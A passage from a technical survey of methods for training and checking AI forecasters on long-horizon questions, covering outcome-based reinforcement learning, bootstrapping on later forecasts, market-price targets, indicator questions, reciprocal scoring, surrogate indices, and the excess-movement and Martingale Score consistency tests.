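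*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from training on outcomes for unlikely events. No single model in the paper had a better Brier score than Polymarket. When the market price was between 40% and 60%, the best model's simulated bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. When the market was highly confident, its bets did no better than chance.

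### Several forecasts scored against one outcome

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, to forecast the same event on several dates. Their training set has 3,965 pairs of an event and a date, covering 1,028 Polymarket events, or about four dates per event. On each date, the model searches the news published so far, reads articles, runs calculations if it needs to and gives a probability for each possible answer. Training then scores every forecast against the outcome.

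AlphaBet trains every forecast on the final outcome, whereas bootstrapping would train earlier forecasts on later ones. Suppose a model gives an event a 20% chance in January, 40% in February and 70% in March, and the event happens in April. AlphaBet's target for all three forecasts is 100%. Bootstrapping would set the targets at 40%, 70% and 100%, so the January forecast would have its target by February. On a 30-year question, AlphaBet's method would supply no targets until the question resolved.

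The next table gives results on two sets of questions from March to May 2026. Its Brier scores add up the squared errors for all possible answers, so a yes-or-no question scores twice what it would under the formula used so far.

| GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX | Accuracy, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
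| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Trained on several dates, with notes from earlier dates | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 | 55.2% |

Training on several dates accounted for 40% of the total improvement on Forecast-Dojo. The benefit was largest for early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event settled, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

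The most likely explanation is that one version trained on almost four times as many different situations, since both versions used the same events and made the same number of updates. The training never compared one forecast of an event with the next, so the result doesn't show that the model learned how its forecasts should change over time. The 3,965 forecasts also share only 1,028 outcomes, so a surprising outcome that makes one forecast's target misleading does the same to the other forecasts of that event.

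Ye, Zhang and colleagues also tested separately how well the models found evidence and how well they turned it into a probability. They gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to several other models, which forecast without doing their own research. The trained model's articles improved these forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016 over the untrained model's. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. It did better by 0.035 even with no articles, so part of what it learned was to give more sensible probabilities in general.

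### A training step that hides rare jumps

Like *Future-as-Label*, AlphaBet favors the better-scoring of several answers to the same question. The original version of this method, group relative policy optimization, divides each score's distance from the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye, Zhang and colleagues prove that this division trains the model toward the wrong probability unless the scores vary equally under every outcome.

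Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores matters for long questions because it makes the forecast settle at the median of the targets instead of their average. Suppose the answers in a group are all close to p and the target is T. Under the Brier score, an answer of p + e does better than p by about 2(T − p)e. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of T − p and leaves only its sign, so a target far from p moves the forecast no more than a near one does.

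For an event with a 10% chance, 90% of the outcomes are "no", so the median is zero. Bootstrapping has the same problem. In the example of the scientific assessment, next year's forecast had an 80% chance of being 5% and a 20% chance of being 30%. The average is 10%, but the median is 5%, and training would push today's forecast there. (If the answers in a group differ by more than a typical small revision, small revisions keep roughly their proper weight, but large jumps still count for too little.)

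In AlphaBet's experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme and worsened the Brier and log scores. The model's top answer was still right about as often as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Future-as-Label* and Mantic both leave the division out, and anyone training on forecasts of unlikely events should do the same.

### Do later forecasts contain more information?

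Bootstrapping can teach a forecaster something only if its later forecasts are better than its earlier ones. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models on 230 Polymarket events. It replays past events and lets a model search an archive of 18.8 million news articles, showing only those published by the date of the forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score, first third of the event | Brier score, last third |
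|---|---|---|
| Models without research tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Models with research tools | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The average penalty for models with research tools fell by about 10%, compared with 27% for the market. If these drops roughly reflect how much uncertainty each forecaster lost, the market's later forecasts would correct a wrong starting probability more than twice as fast as those models' forecasts would. The models without tools received no news, and their forecasts barely improved when repeated.

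Ye, Wang and colleagues also estimated how much new evidence appeared between one forecast and the next, using notes made by the other models. The Brier score improved by 0.071 in the quarter of intervals with the most new evidence, but by only 0.007 in the quarter with the least. Most years of a 30-year question are likely to resemble the intervals with the least new evidence.

Forecast-Dojo excludes events whose market price hardly moved and favors forecast dates with large price changes or many news articles. This selection makes sense for a test of research skill, but it would make bootstrapping look more useful than it is on a typical long question.

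Forecast-Dojo also excludes events if the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that occurred, which could distort what a model learns about rare events. If "nearly certain" means 97%, then out of 1,000 events with a 3% chance, this rule would remove about 970 that didn't happen and keep about 30 that did. AlphaBet's training events come from the same collection.

In some of the tests, the models could pass notes from one forecast date to the next. The notes lowered the cost of a forecast by a median of 24% for the five commercial models, and from $5.85 to $3.90 for GPT-5.5. But they improved the Brier score for only six of the 12 models, and AlphaBet did slightly worse with them. Notes could also be a problem for bootstrapping, because a model that reads its old forecast may repeat it, and the resulting small revision would hide the mistake.

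### Lessons written before the outcome

Milkyway is the closest of these systems to learning from revisions before a question resolves, but it doesn't train the model. In Milkyway, described in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model forecasts the same question several times and writes a note each time. An editing program compares the notes to find what earlier attempts missed, then writes short instructions about what to track, how to check evidence and when to remain uncertain. The model uses these instructions in its next attempt at the same question. The editor may not store predicted answers or facts about the case.

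To test the effect of the instructions, the researchers compared this system with one that had no memory and one that could keep free-form notes of the same total length. The table shows how many points each version's score rose between four days and one day before resolution.

| Model and date | Questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Milkyway's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, May 5 | 35 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
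| GPT-5.4, May 6 | 28 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, May 6 | 28 | 3.7 | not tested | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, May 6 | 28 | 4.5 | not tested | 15.5 |

The instructions couldn't affect a forecast until two days before resolution, because the editor first needed two sets of notes to compare. Milkyway pulled ahead only after that point, which supports the claim that the instructions helped. But the samples are small, and three of the four rows come from the same day's questions.

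Wei and colleagues' own example is less convincing. The question was about a figure for migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the right answer was 4.48.

| Days before resolution | No memory | Free-form notes | Milkyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 27.10 | 35.20 |
| 3 | 33.60 | 28.10 | 5.46 |
| 2 | 27.50 | 27.10 | 5.23 |
| 1 | 27.18 | 27.30 | 5.24 |

Milkyway's large correction came three days before resolution, when no instructions could yet have reached the model. The instructions may have kept the model using the right source in later attempts, but they don't explain how it found that source.

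With free-form notes, the model's answers stayed between 27.1 and 28.1 because it kept using the wrong statistic. Bootstrapping, which trains each answer on the next, would have produced tiny penalties and left the answer six times too high.

Milkyway mostly corrects research procedure. An instruction to use a particular official statistic could stay useful for decades, and a developer could write it long before the outcome. But the developer couldn't tell from that instruction whether a 10% forecast should have been 20%. Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether instructions from one question help with others.

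Another system, UniPat's Echo, may reward the reasoning process on questions that are still open. *OracleProto* (2026) describes it that way in one sentence, but Wei and colleagues list Echo among systems that learn from resolved questions. Neither gives a design or a result for such a reward, so it's unclear what Echo learns before questions resolve. The reward would have to come from a grader that doesn't know the answer, and relying on such a grader was the weakness in the long-range training of Requiem, Arun's invented model.

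### Market prices as targets

A market price is available immediately and is less random than an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) measured the benefit of reducing randomness, using school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of a small model trained on the true answers. Another trained on random results of 0 or 100, with each true answer used as the percentage chance of getting 100. After 512 problems, the first version got about 75% right and the second about 65%. A third, rewarded only for using the right answer format, got about 67.5%, so training on the random results was slightly worse than giving no feedback on the answers.

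Levy then trained models on the current prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket. Measured against the market's probabilities, the average log penalty of the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 1.66 to 0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62. This test measures agreement with the market, so it can't show whether the trained model was better at predicting events.

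When Levy used outcomes as targets instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. That experiment used different questions and a different way of finding evidence, so it isn't a clean comparison. Levy's training also divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and in an October 2026 note Levy says this weakens the results for outcomes. *Future-as-Label* and Mantic left out the division and their models did not collapse this way, though they also trained larger models.

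The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) concludes that rewards based on outcomes and rewards based on market prices "trade variance for bias." An outcome is authoritative but gives little information about which step in the model's research or reasoning helped. Prices supply more frequent targets, but they can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes.

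Whether outcomes or prices are better to train on depends on how many similar questions the developer has. For an event with a 10% chance, the average of n independent outcomes has a variance of 0.09/n. A price that is always 3 points too high has a squared error of 0.0009, however many questions there are. The two errors are equal at 100 questions, and outcomes are better above that. For 30-year questions, where a developer may have no outcomes, even a biased price could be useful.

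Developers can also train a model on both market prices and outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that accepts any answer up to 15 percentage points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any answer from 60% to 75% counts as correct. This limits how far a single surprising outcome can shift the model's forecasts.

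### The proposal to train on later forecasts

Levy's prices came from the same time as the model's forecasts, so they contained no later news. Lee and colleagues propose using a later price, or the model's own later forecast if there is no market.

In their example of a SpaceX launch, a forecaster gives a probability in December, the results of an early test arrive in February, and the outcome follows in March. In their simulations, the February price was sometimes a better target than either the December price or the outcome, especially when forecasters had misjudged the chance that the test would succeed.

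Training a forecast on a later one can correct a wrong estimate of how likely an intermediate event is. Suppose the launch has a 60% chance after a successful test and a 10% chance after a failed one. The test has a 50% chance of success, but forecasters think it has an 80% chance, so their December forecast for the launch is 50% when it should be 35%. If they know the chances after each test result correctly, their February forecast is equally likely to be 60% or 10%. It averages 35%, so training the December forecast on it removes the whole error.

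Now suppose the forecasters are right about the test but wrong about what follows, and the true chance after a successful test is only 40%. The December forecast should be 25%, but the average February forecast is still 35%, so training on February's forecasts would not correct the error. For a 30-year question, training on next year's forecast can correct a mistake about next year's events, but it may preserve a mistake about the 29 years after that.

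Lee and colleagues suggest that later prices are especially good targets when they have moved far from the original price and are close to 0% or 100%. Using only those cases could make forecasts of unlikely events too high. Suppose a 10% forecast has about an 8% chance of rising to 98% and otherwise falls to 2%. If the developer trains only on changes of at least 10 points, every target is 98%. Temporal consistency applies to the average of all later forecasts, so the developer has to keep the small revisions too.

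They also suggest using later forecasts as training targets for questions with no clear resolution, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. But there would be no clear outcome to correct those targets.

Lee and colleagues support this proposal with a simulation, but nobody appears to have tested it on real events. The training methods that Xu and colleagues compare include rewards based on outcomes, market prices and numerical errors, but none uses a later forecast as the target for an event. The nearest published test is the text-classification work by Maystre and colleagues, in which every answer was already known.

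### From weeks to decades

AlphaBet's training events opened and closed within seven months, about a fiftieth of 30 years. The test of Milkyway's instructions covered three days. The problem with dividing by the standard deviation is mathematical, so it applies at any horizon. The benefit of training on several dates might also extend to forecasts decades ahead, especially since it was largest for the earliest forecasts, but nobody has measured it beyond a few months.

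The event frequencies a model learns are less likely to transfer to decades-long forecasts. Mantic reports that 18.8% of comparable questions in an earlier Metaculus tournament resolved "yes". Forecasting 18.8% on every question in the next tournament would have scored 22.3 points, almost half of the trained model's 45.8. This rate helps with short tournament questions, but not with estimating how often 30-year questions about catastrophes will resolve "yes".

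Developers could test bootstrapping on short questions now. A 30-day question with daily forecasts has as many steps as a 30-year question with yearly forecasts. If evidence arrives evenly, each step also resolves the same share of the initial uncertainty. Forecast-Dojo lets developers change the forecast dates, so they could train one model on the next day's forecast, another on the outcome and a third on a mixture of the two, then compare all three on later events.

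With 1,028 independent events with forecasts that started near 10%, such a test could detect a bias of about 0.06 percentage points per link at two standard errors, far smaller than the 0.5 points per link that turned a 10% forecast into 25% in the earlier example. At GPT-5.5's price of $5.85 per forecast, one forecast a day for all these events would cost about $180,000, though a small open model should be much cheaper. The test would measure how errors build up over 30 links, but in one month it couldn't reproduce events that affect every question for decades or the repeated replacement of the model.

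## Using nearer events as stand-ins for the distant outcome

A developer who can't wait 30 years for an outcome can ask the forecaster about nearer events that would change the 30-year forecast. Such an event, called an indicator, gives the forecaster a real outcome to learn from within a few years. Another skilled group's forecast or the early effects of a policy can also stand in for the distant outcome. All of these bring feedback sooner, but they rely on assumptions about how the stand-in relates to the distant outcome.

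### How much an indicator can move a forecast

Suppose the event in the running example is a catastrophe, and there is a 40% chance that a warning sign appears within five years. If the sign appears, the forecast rises from 10% to 15%. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 6.7%.

Write c for the chance of the warning sign, p₁ for the forecast if it appears and p₀ for the forecast if it doesn't. Temporal consistency requires today's forecast to equal cp₁ + (1 − c)p₀. The forecast therefore rises by (1 − c)(p₁ − p₀) with probability c, and falls by c(p₁ − p₀) with probability 1 − c. Squaring these revisions and averaging them gives the expected movement:

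c(1 − c)(p₁ − p₀)².

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.083² = 0.0017, or 1.9% of the 0.09 uncertainty in a 10% forecast. If evidence arrived evenly, each year would supply nearly twice as much.

| Indicator for a 10% forecast | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Expected movement | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning sign | 40% | 15% | 6.7% | 0.0017 | 1.9% |
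| An event that is almost certain | 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.0002 | 0.3% |
| A rare but alarming event | 2% | 50% | 9.2% | 0.0033 | 3.6% |
| The scientific assessment from earlier | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.01 | 11% |
| A step the catastrophe requires | 40% | 25% | 0% | 0.015 | 17% |

A developer should look for events that could easily go either way and whose outcomes would greatly change the long-range forecast. Steps that the catastrophe requires are especially useful, because if one of them doesn't happen, the catastrophe can't either.

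Several indicators may also give the forecaster the same information. In their report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend warning signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another. If each new warning sign still supplied 0.0017 after the forecaster had learned about the others, the forecaster would need 27 to remove half the uncertainty.

As with the test before the SpaceX launch, watching indicators resolve can show whether the 40% chance of a warning sign was right, but it can't test the 15% risk if the sign appears or the 6.7% risk if it doesn't. If the risk after a warning sign were really 30%, the 30-year forecast should be 16%, and checking more warning signs wouldn't uncover the error.

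Accuracy on near questions has so far been a poor guide to who is right about distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes was almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of long-run risk.

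### Finding indicators by interview

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a systematic way to find indicators. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The distant question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

Interviewees first gave their own probability of the distant outcome. They then named events, usually for three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their forecast. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and shows the probability of what follows. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of the most valuable questions came from their interview.

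The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with detailed rules for resolving them. They adjusted thresholds where necessary so that neither answer was nearly certain.

Eight superforecasters then judged the questions, spending about a minute on each. Most of the questions that did well went into a longer survey, where the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each one. They gave the chance of the indicator and the chance of extinction if it happened. Temporal consistency determines the remaining forecast:

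p₀ = (p − cp₁)/(1 − c).

If someone's answers made p₀ negative, the survey prompted them to revise those answers. Eleven experts worried about AI risk answered shorter versions of the survey. Their average forecast of extinction was 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by the percentage of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared revisions. The warning sign with a 40% chance would score 2.8% on this measure.

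| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
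| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Even the best indicators for 2030 would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. They were still much more informative than popular AI questions from forecasting websites, the best of which scored 0.28% with the superforecasters. Among questions with 2030 deadlines, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

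The rankings are fragile. One superforecaster supplied most of the 3.6% for the second question in the table. They gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which would remove 25% of the uncertainty. The other seven superforecasters' average score was about 0.5%. One strong opinion also raised the score of the top question, which the researchers had dropped after the one-minute judgments and added back later. No two individual questions had average scores that differed by a statistically significant amount.

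The choice of measure also matters for rare events. That superforecaster's answers score 25% when measured by divergence but only 5% when measured by squared revisions. A developer who trains with the Brier score should therefore rank indicators with the formula for expected movement. In this case the answer has a 99.5% chance of being "no", which would lower the forecast only from 0.1% to 0.05%.

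Questions resolving in 2030 would remove an average of 0.6% of the experts' uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070. A developer who chooses the more informative questions as indicators may therefore still have to wait decades for them to resolve.

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters about every combination of answers to four of the best questions. The average forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high if all four turned out badly and 0.3 times as high if none did. Between the main survey and this one, two of the seven participants had roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios could explain these increases.

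### Indicators that could settle a disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project that looked for questions that explain why people disagree about AI risk. It brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts with opposing views, who gave conditional forecasts on possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers might change their minds. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* summarizes the approach as asking everyone many conditional questions about the same final outcome, then comparing which questions matter to each person.

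An indicator that would change two forecasts may not bring them closer. Suppose one forecaster gives the distant outcome a 20% chance and another gives it 1%, and they agree on how likely the indicator is. Each expects their own forecast to stay the same, on average, after learning whether the indicator occurred, so the expected gap between them can't be less than today's 19 points.

The two forecasters can expect the gap between their forecasts of the distant outcome to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the indicator is. Suppose the worried forecaster gives the indicator a 60% chance, and would move their forecast of the outcome to 30% after "yes" and 5% after "no". The skeptic gives the indicator a 10% chance, and would move to 8% or 0.2%. The gap would then be 22 points after "yes" and about 5 after "no". The worried forecaster expects an average gap of 15 points, and the skeptic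 expects 6.5. Such questions are also useful for training, because the answers show which forecaster predicted the near future better.

### Predicting another group's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, groups of skilled forecasters predict one another's answers, so they can be scored without waiting even for an indicator. However, the other group's answer can be biased, as a market price can.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the incentives with a question about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Three forecasters can each answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of the three numbers could become the shared answer, because nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if everyone knows that one forecaster always does the serious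 work, and expects such work to lead to the same answer, the only stable choice is 500 million.

The method therefore needs forecasters who trust one another to make an effort. It can also discourage them from using private information. Someone who has read an obscure but useful article does better by ignoring it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

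Researchers tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including oil prices, Covid cases and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the real outcomes, and another competed based on how close theirs were to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery for prizes regardless of accuracy.

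| Basis for the prize | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

These errors are on a standardized scale, and lower is better. On best estimates alone, the group that predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as the group that predicted the outcomes. It did slightly worse when the researchers included the ranges that participants gave around their estimates. Both groups did better than the lottery group.

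However, the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so participants who predicted their answers were predicting people with a direct incentive to be right. When two teams predict each other's answers to a question that nobody can score, their only incentive to be right is their own wish to be accurate.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each estimated in the summer of 2020 how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from Covid. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. The questions assumed immediate adoption, so forecasters didn't have to consider that governments often adopt mandates because a pandemic is severe.

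The forecasts of total deaths were inaccurate despite agreement on the ranking. Without any new policy, the combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, while the reported figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Reciprocal scores can't reveal a mistake like this if both teams make it, because shared error cancels out. If the right answer is q, the teams have a common error s, and their separate errors are a and b, the difference between their forecasts is

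(q + s + a) − (q + s + b) = a − b.

Reciprocal scoring can reward the teams for reducing their separate errors, a and b, but it does not directly reward them for reducing the error they share, s. Two AI models trained on much of the same text may have a large shared error, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

Karger and colleagues propose giving forecasters a reciprocal version of every question that will take years to resolve. A developer could use the reciprocal scores immediately, then test the method once the questions resolve by checking whether the teams with the best scores also made the most accurate forecasts.

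### Estimating a policy's long-run effect

When a policy's early effects are measurable, economists can use data instead of another group's judgment. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets that both record people's short-term results. Only the first, which comes from an experiment, records who received the policy, and only the second, which covers different people, records long-term outcomes.

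The second dataset supplies a formula for predicting the long-term outcome from the short-term results and people's earlier characteristics. The economist applies this formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index. If the experiment assigned the policy at random, the estimated long-term effect is

E[μ(S, X) | policy] − E[μ(S, X) | no policy],

where S stands for the short-term results, X for the earlier characteristics, and μ(S, X) for the average long-term outcome among people in the second dataset with those values.

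Suppose smaller classes raise math scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In other data, each extra math point predicts a 0.3-percentage-point higher chance of finishing high school, and each extra reading point predicts a 0.2-percentage-point higher chance. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 percentage points.

The method assumes that the policy affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. Smaller classes would violate this assumption if they also improved social skills that test scores don't capture. The method also assumes that the short-term measures predict the outcome equally well in both datasets. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising. Clicks on an informative ad may predict sales, but a clickbait ad can get many clicks without making anyone want the product.

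Two separate datasets, one recording the policy and the other the long-term outcome, provably can't test the assumptions behind using nearer events as stand-ins. Testing them requires observing both the policy and the long-term outcome in the same people.

Athey and colleagues had long-term results from a randomized trial of a job-training program in Riverside, California, with 5,445 participants, but treated those results as unknown. They derived the prediction formula from data on 13,725 people in three other places. Over nine years, the Riverside program had raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

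| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far | Estimated nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The early effect was much larger than the nine-year average because the benefits faded. With six quarters of data, the surrogate index almost matched that average, and its standard error was about 35% smaller than the trial's.

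This test was easier than it appears, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. Those quarters contributed 6 × 11.7 / 36 = 1.95 points, about 30% of the total effect. The researchers also needed the actual nine-year result to know that six quarters were enough and three were not. They hope to build a library of short-term measures that have predicted long-term effects in several studies, so that later researchers can reuse them.

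Other checks have had encouraging but imperfect results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), once the first month of data was available, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* compared the method with the results of nine long-running trials in development economics. The method underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the short-term measures missed some of the programs' effects. Its standard errors were 52% as large as the trials' own.

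If the bias were always 0.05, the surrogate index would have a lower expected squared error than a trial with a standard error above about 0.06. Economists might therefore prefer it to a small trial even after the long-term results were available. The study couldn't show whether the bias grows as the gap between the early measures and the outcome lengthens, which matters most for a 30-year question.

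The bias can also go the other way. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) considers hidden factors that affect both short-term and long-term results. These factors can make the surrogate index overestimate a policy's benefits, even if the policy works entirely through the short-term measures. In the worst case, a product change increases customers' use in the short run but drives them away in the long run.

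For catastrophes, the second dataset doesn't exist, because nobody has records of many worlds that show which had the warning sign and which ended in catastrophe. Instead, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the warning sign appears (p₁) and if it doesn't (p₀). The estimated effect of a policy on the risk of catastrophe is then the change in the chance of the warning sign multiplied by p₁ − p₀. Suppose a safety rule lowers the chance of the warning sign from 40% to 28%, and p₁ and p₀ are still 15% and 6.7%. The estimated risk of catastrophe then falls by 0.12 × 8.3, or about 1 percentage point.

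A trial might be able to measure the 12-point drop in the chance of the warning sign, but the 8.3-point gap would still be a judgment. The calculation also assumes that this gap stays the same after the rule takes effect. If the rule only made companies better at hiding warning signs, the calculation would still give a 1-point reduction, even though the danger had not fallen.

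## Checking a long-range forecaster before the outcome is known

A developer can find some faults in a 30-year forecaster long before the 30 years are up. The simplest checks need only a record of its forecasts. Temporal consistency requires that nobody can predict the direction of the next revision from what the forecaster already knew, so a pattern in the revisions suggests a mistake. Other checks compare the revisions with the news or score the forecaster on questions that resolve sooner.

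### The excess-movement test

Augenblick and Rabin turn their theorem about movement into a test. The developer squares each revision and subtracts the fall in uncertainty from that revision. For a rational forecaster, the result is zero on average. If the average over many revisions is more than about two standard errors from zero, the forecaster is probably misreading evidence or started from the wrong probability.

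For a revision from p to p′, the test's result is (2p − 1)(p − p′). When p is 10%, this is 0.8 × (p′ − p), so if all the forecasts start near 10%, the test only measures whether they tend to rise or fall. When p is 50%, the result is always zero, so a forecaster that went from 50% to 75% every time would pass.

The test assumes that the average roughly follows a bell curve, which is false when nearly all the revisions are tiny. If a 10% forecast falls slightly in each of 30 quiet years, the revisions are almost the same size, so the test would almost certainly reject a perfect forecaster.

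This is why Augenblick and Rabin say total movement should be at least 3. They chose this figure by simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of revisions that rational forecasters could make. With a total of 3, a test meant to reject rational forecasters 5% of the time rejected them less than 10% of the time for 97% of the mixtures.

In the running example, expected movement is 0.003 a year, so reaching a total of 3 takes about 1,000 question-years. If the only new information is whether the event has happened, reaching that total takes about four events, however many years without an event the developer collects. A question that starts at 10% and is followed to resolution supplies 0.09 on average, so 34 such questions are enough.

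Meeting this minimum makes the test valid, but the test can still miss most faults. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with known faults on questions where forecasts started at 50% and continued until they were almost certain. The table shows how often the test detected each fault, with the strength of evidence and beliefs measured in log-odds.

| Fault | 10 questions | 30 questions | 100 questions |
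|---|---|---|---|
| Treats evidence as 20% stronger than it is | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Treats evidence as 15% weaker than it is | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Loses 5% of its earlier belief at each revision | 9% | 25% | 70% |
| Exaggerates its earlier belief by 20% at each revision | 38% | 76% | 100% |
| Total movement expected from a rational forecaster | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25 |

Ten questions have almost the minimum movement, yet the test missed the first three faults about nine times out of ten. It was still the best of the tests compared for these faults. With 100 questions, checking whether one revision predicted the next caught these three faults only 14 to 24% of the time.

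Forecasts near 10% require even more data. If they move 20% too much, as the human geopolitical forecasts did, the excess is 0.0006 a year, while the result for a single year typically varies by 0.044. It would take about 21,000 question-years for the excess to reach two standard errors.

The test can't detect some faults, however much data the developer has. A forecaster that misunderstands the question and gives excellent probabilities for a slightly different event will pass until the outcome is known. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the total, for example when a forecaster overreacts to news early in the forecast period and underreacts later, so the developer should test each stage separately as well.

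### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler statistic. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict each revision from the forecast before it. A rational forecaster's slope is zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that forecasts tend to move back toward the middle, a sign of overreaction to earlier evidence.

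The experiments covered six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and three types of problem: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed at each step. When the models reasoned by themselves, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of problem.

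The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for the opinions. At 0.037, the gap between two forecasts that start 50 points apart grows by about 1.9 points with each step of reasoning. But in a third of the combinations, the model was told to stick to its first view, and without those the forecasting average is 0.025. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

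He and colleagues also found that combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. This suggests the Martingale Score could stand in for accuracy before outcomes are known. But their models forecast barely better than someone who always answers 50%, and those with a score of 0.04 did worse, so the relationship may not hold among good forecasters.

The revisions in this experiment came from longer reasoning about the same information. This matters for bootstrapping because a developer might let the model reason for longer next year. An entrenching model's forecast would then move away from 50% even if nothing had happened, and training would push today's forecast in the same direction.

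The slope can miss a bias that affects every forecast equally. If every forecast rises by half a point a year, the slope is zero. To see what the excess-movement test would detect, write p̄ for the average forecast, Δ̄ for the average revision and M for the Martingale Score. Average excess movement is then

(1 − 2p̄)Δ̄ − 2M × Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of the forecasts across questions. With an average forecast of 10%, a half-point rise gives an excess of 0.004, more than a whole year's expected movement. With an average forecast of 50%, it gives zero, and both tests miss the bias. The developer should therefore always look at the average revision as well.

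### Separating overreaction from noise

The random noise that adds to excess movement also makes the slope negative, so a rational forecaster again appears to overreact. With noise of variance σ², a rational forecaster's slope is

−σ² / [Var(p) + σ²].

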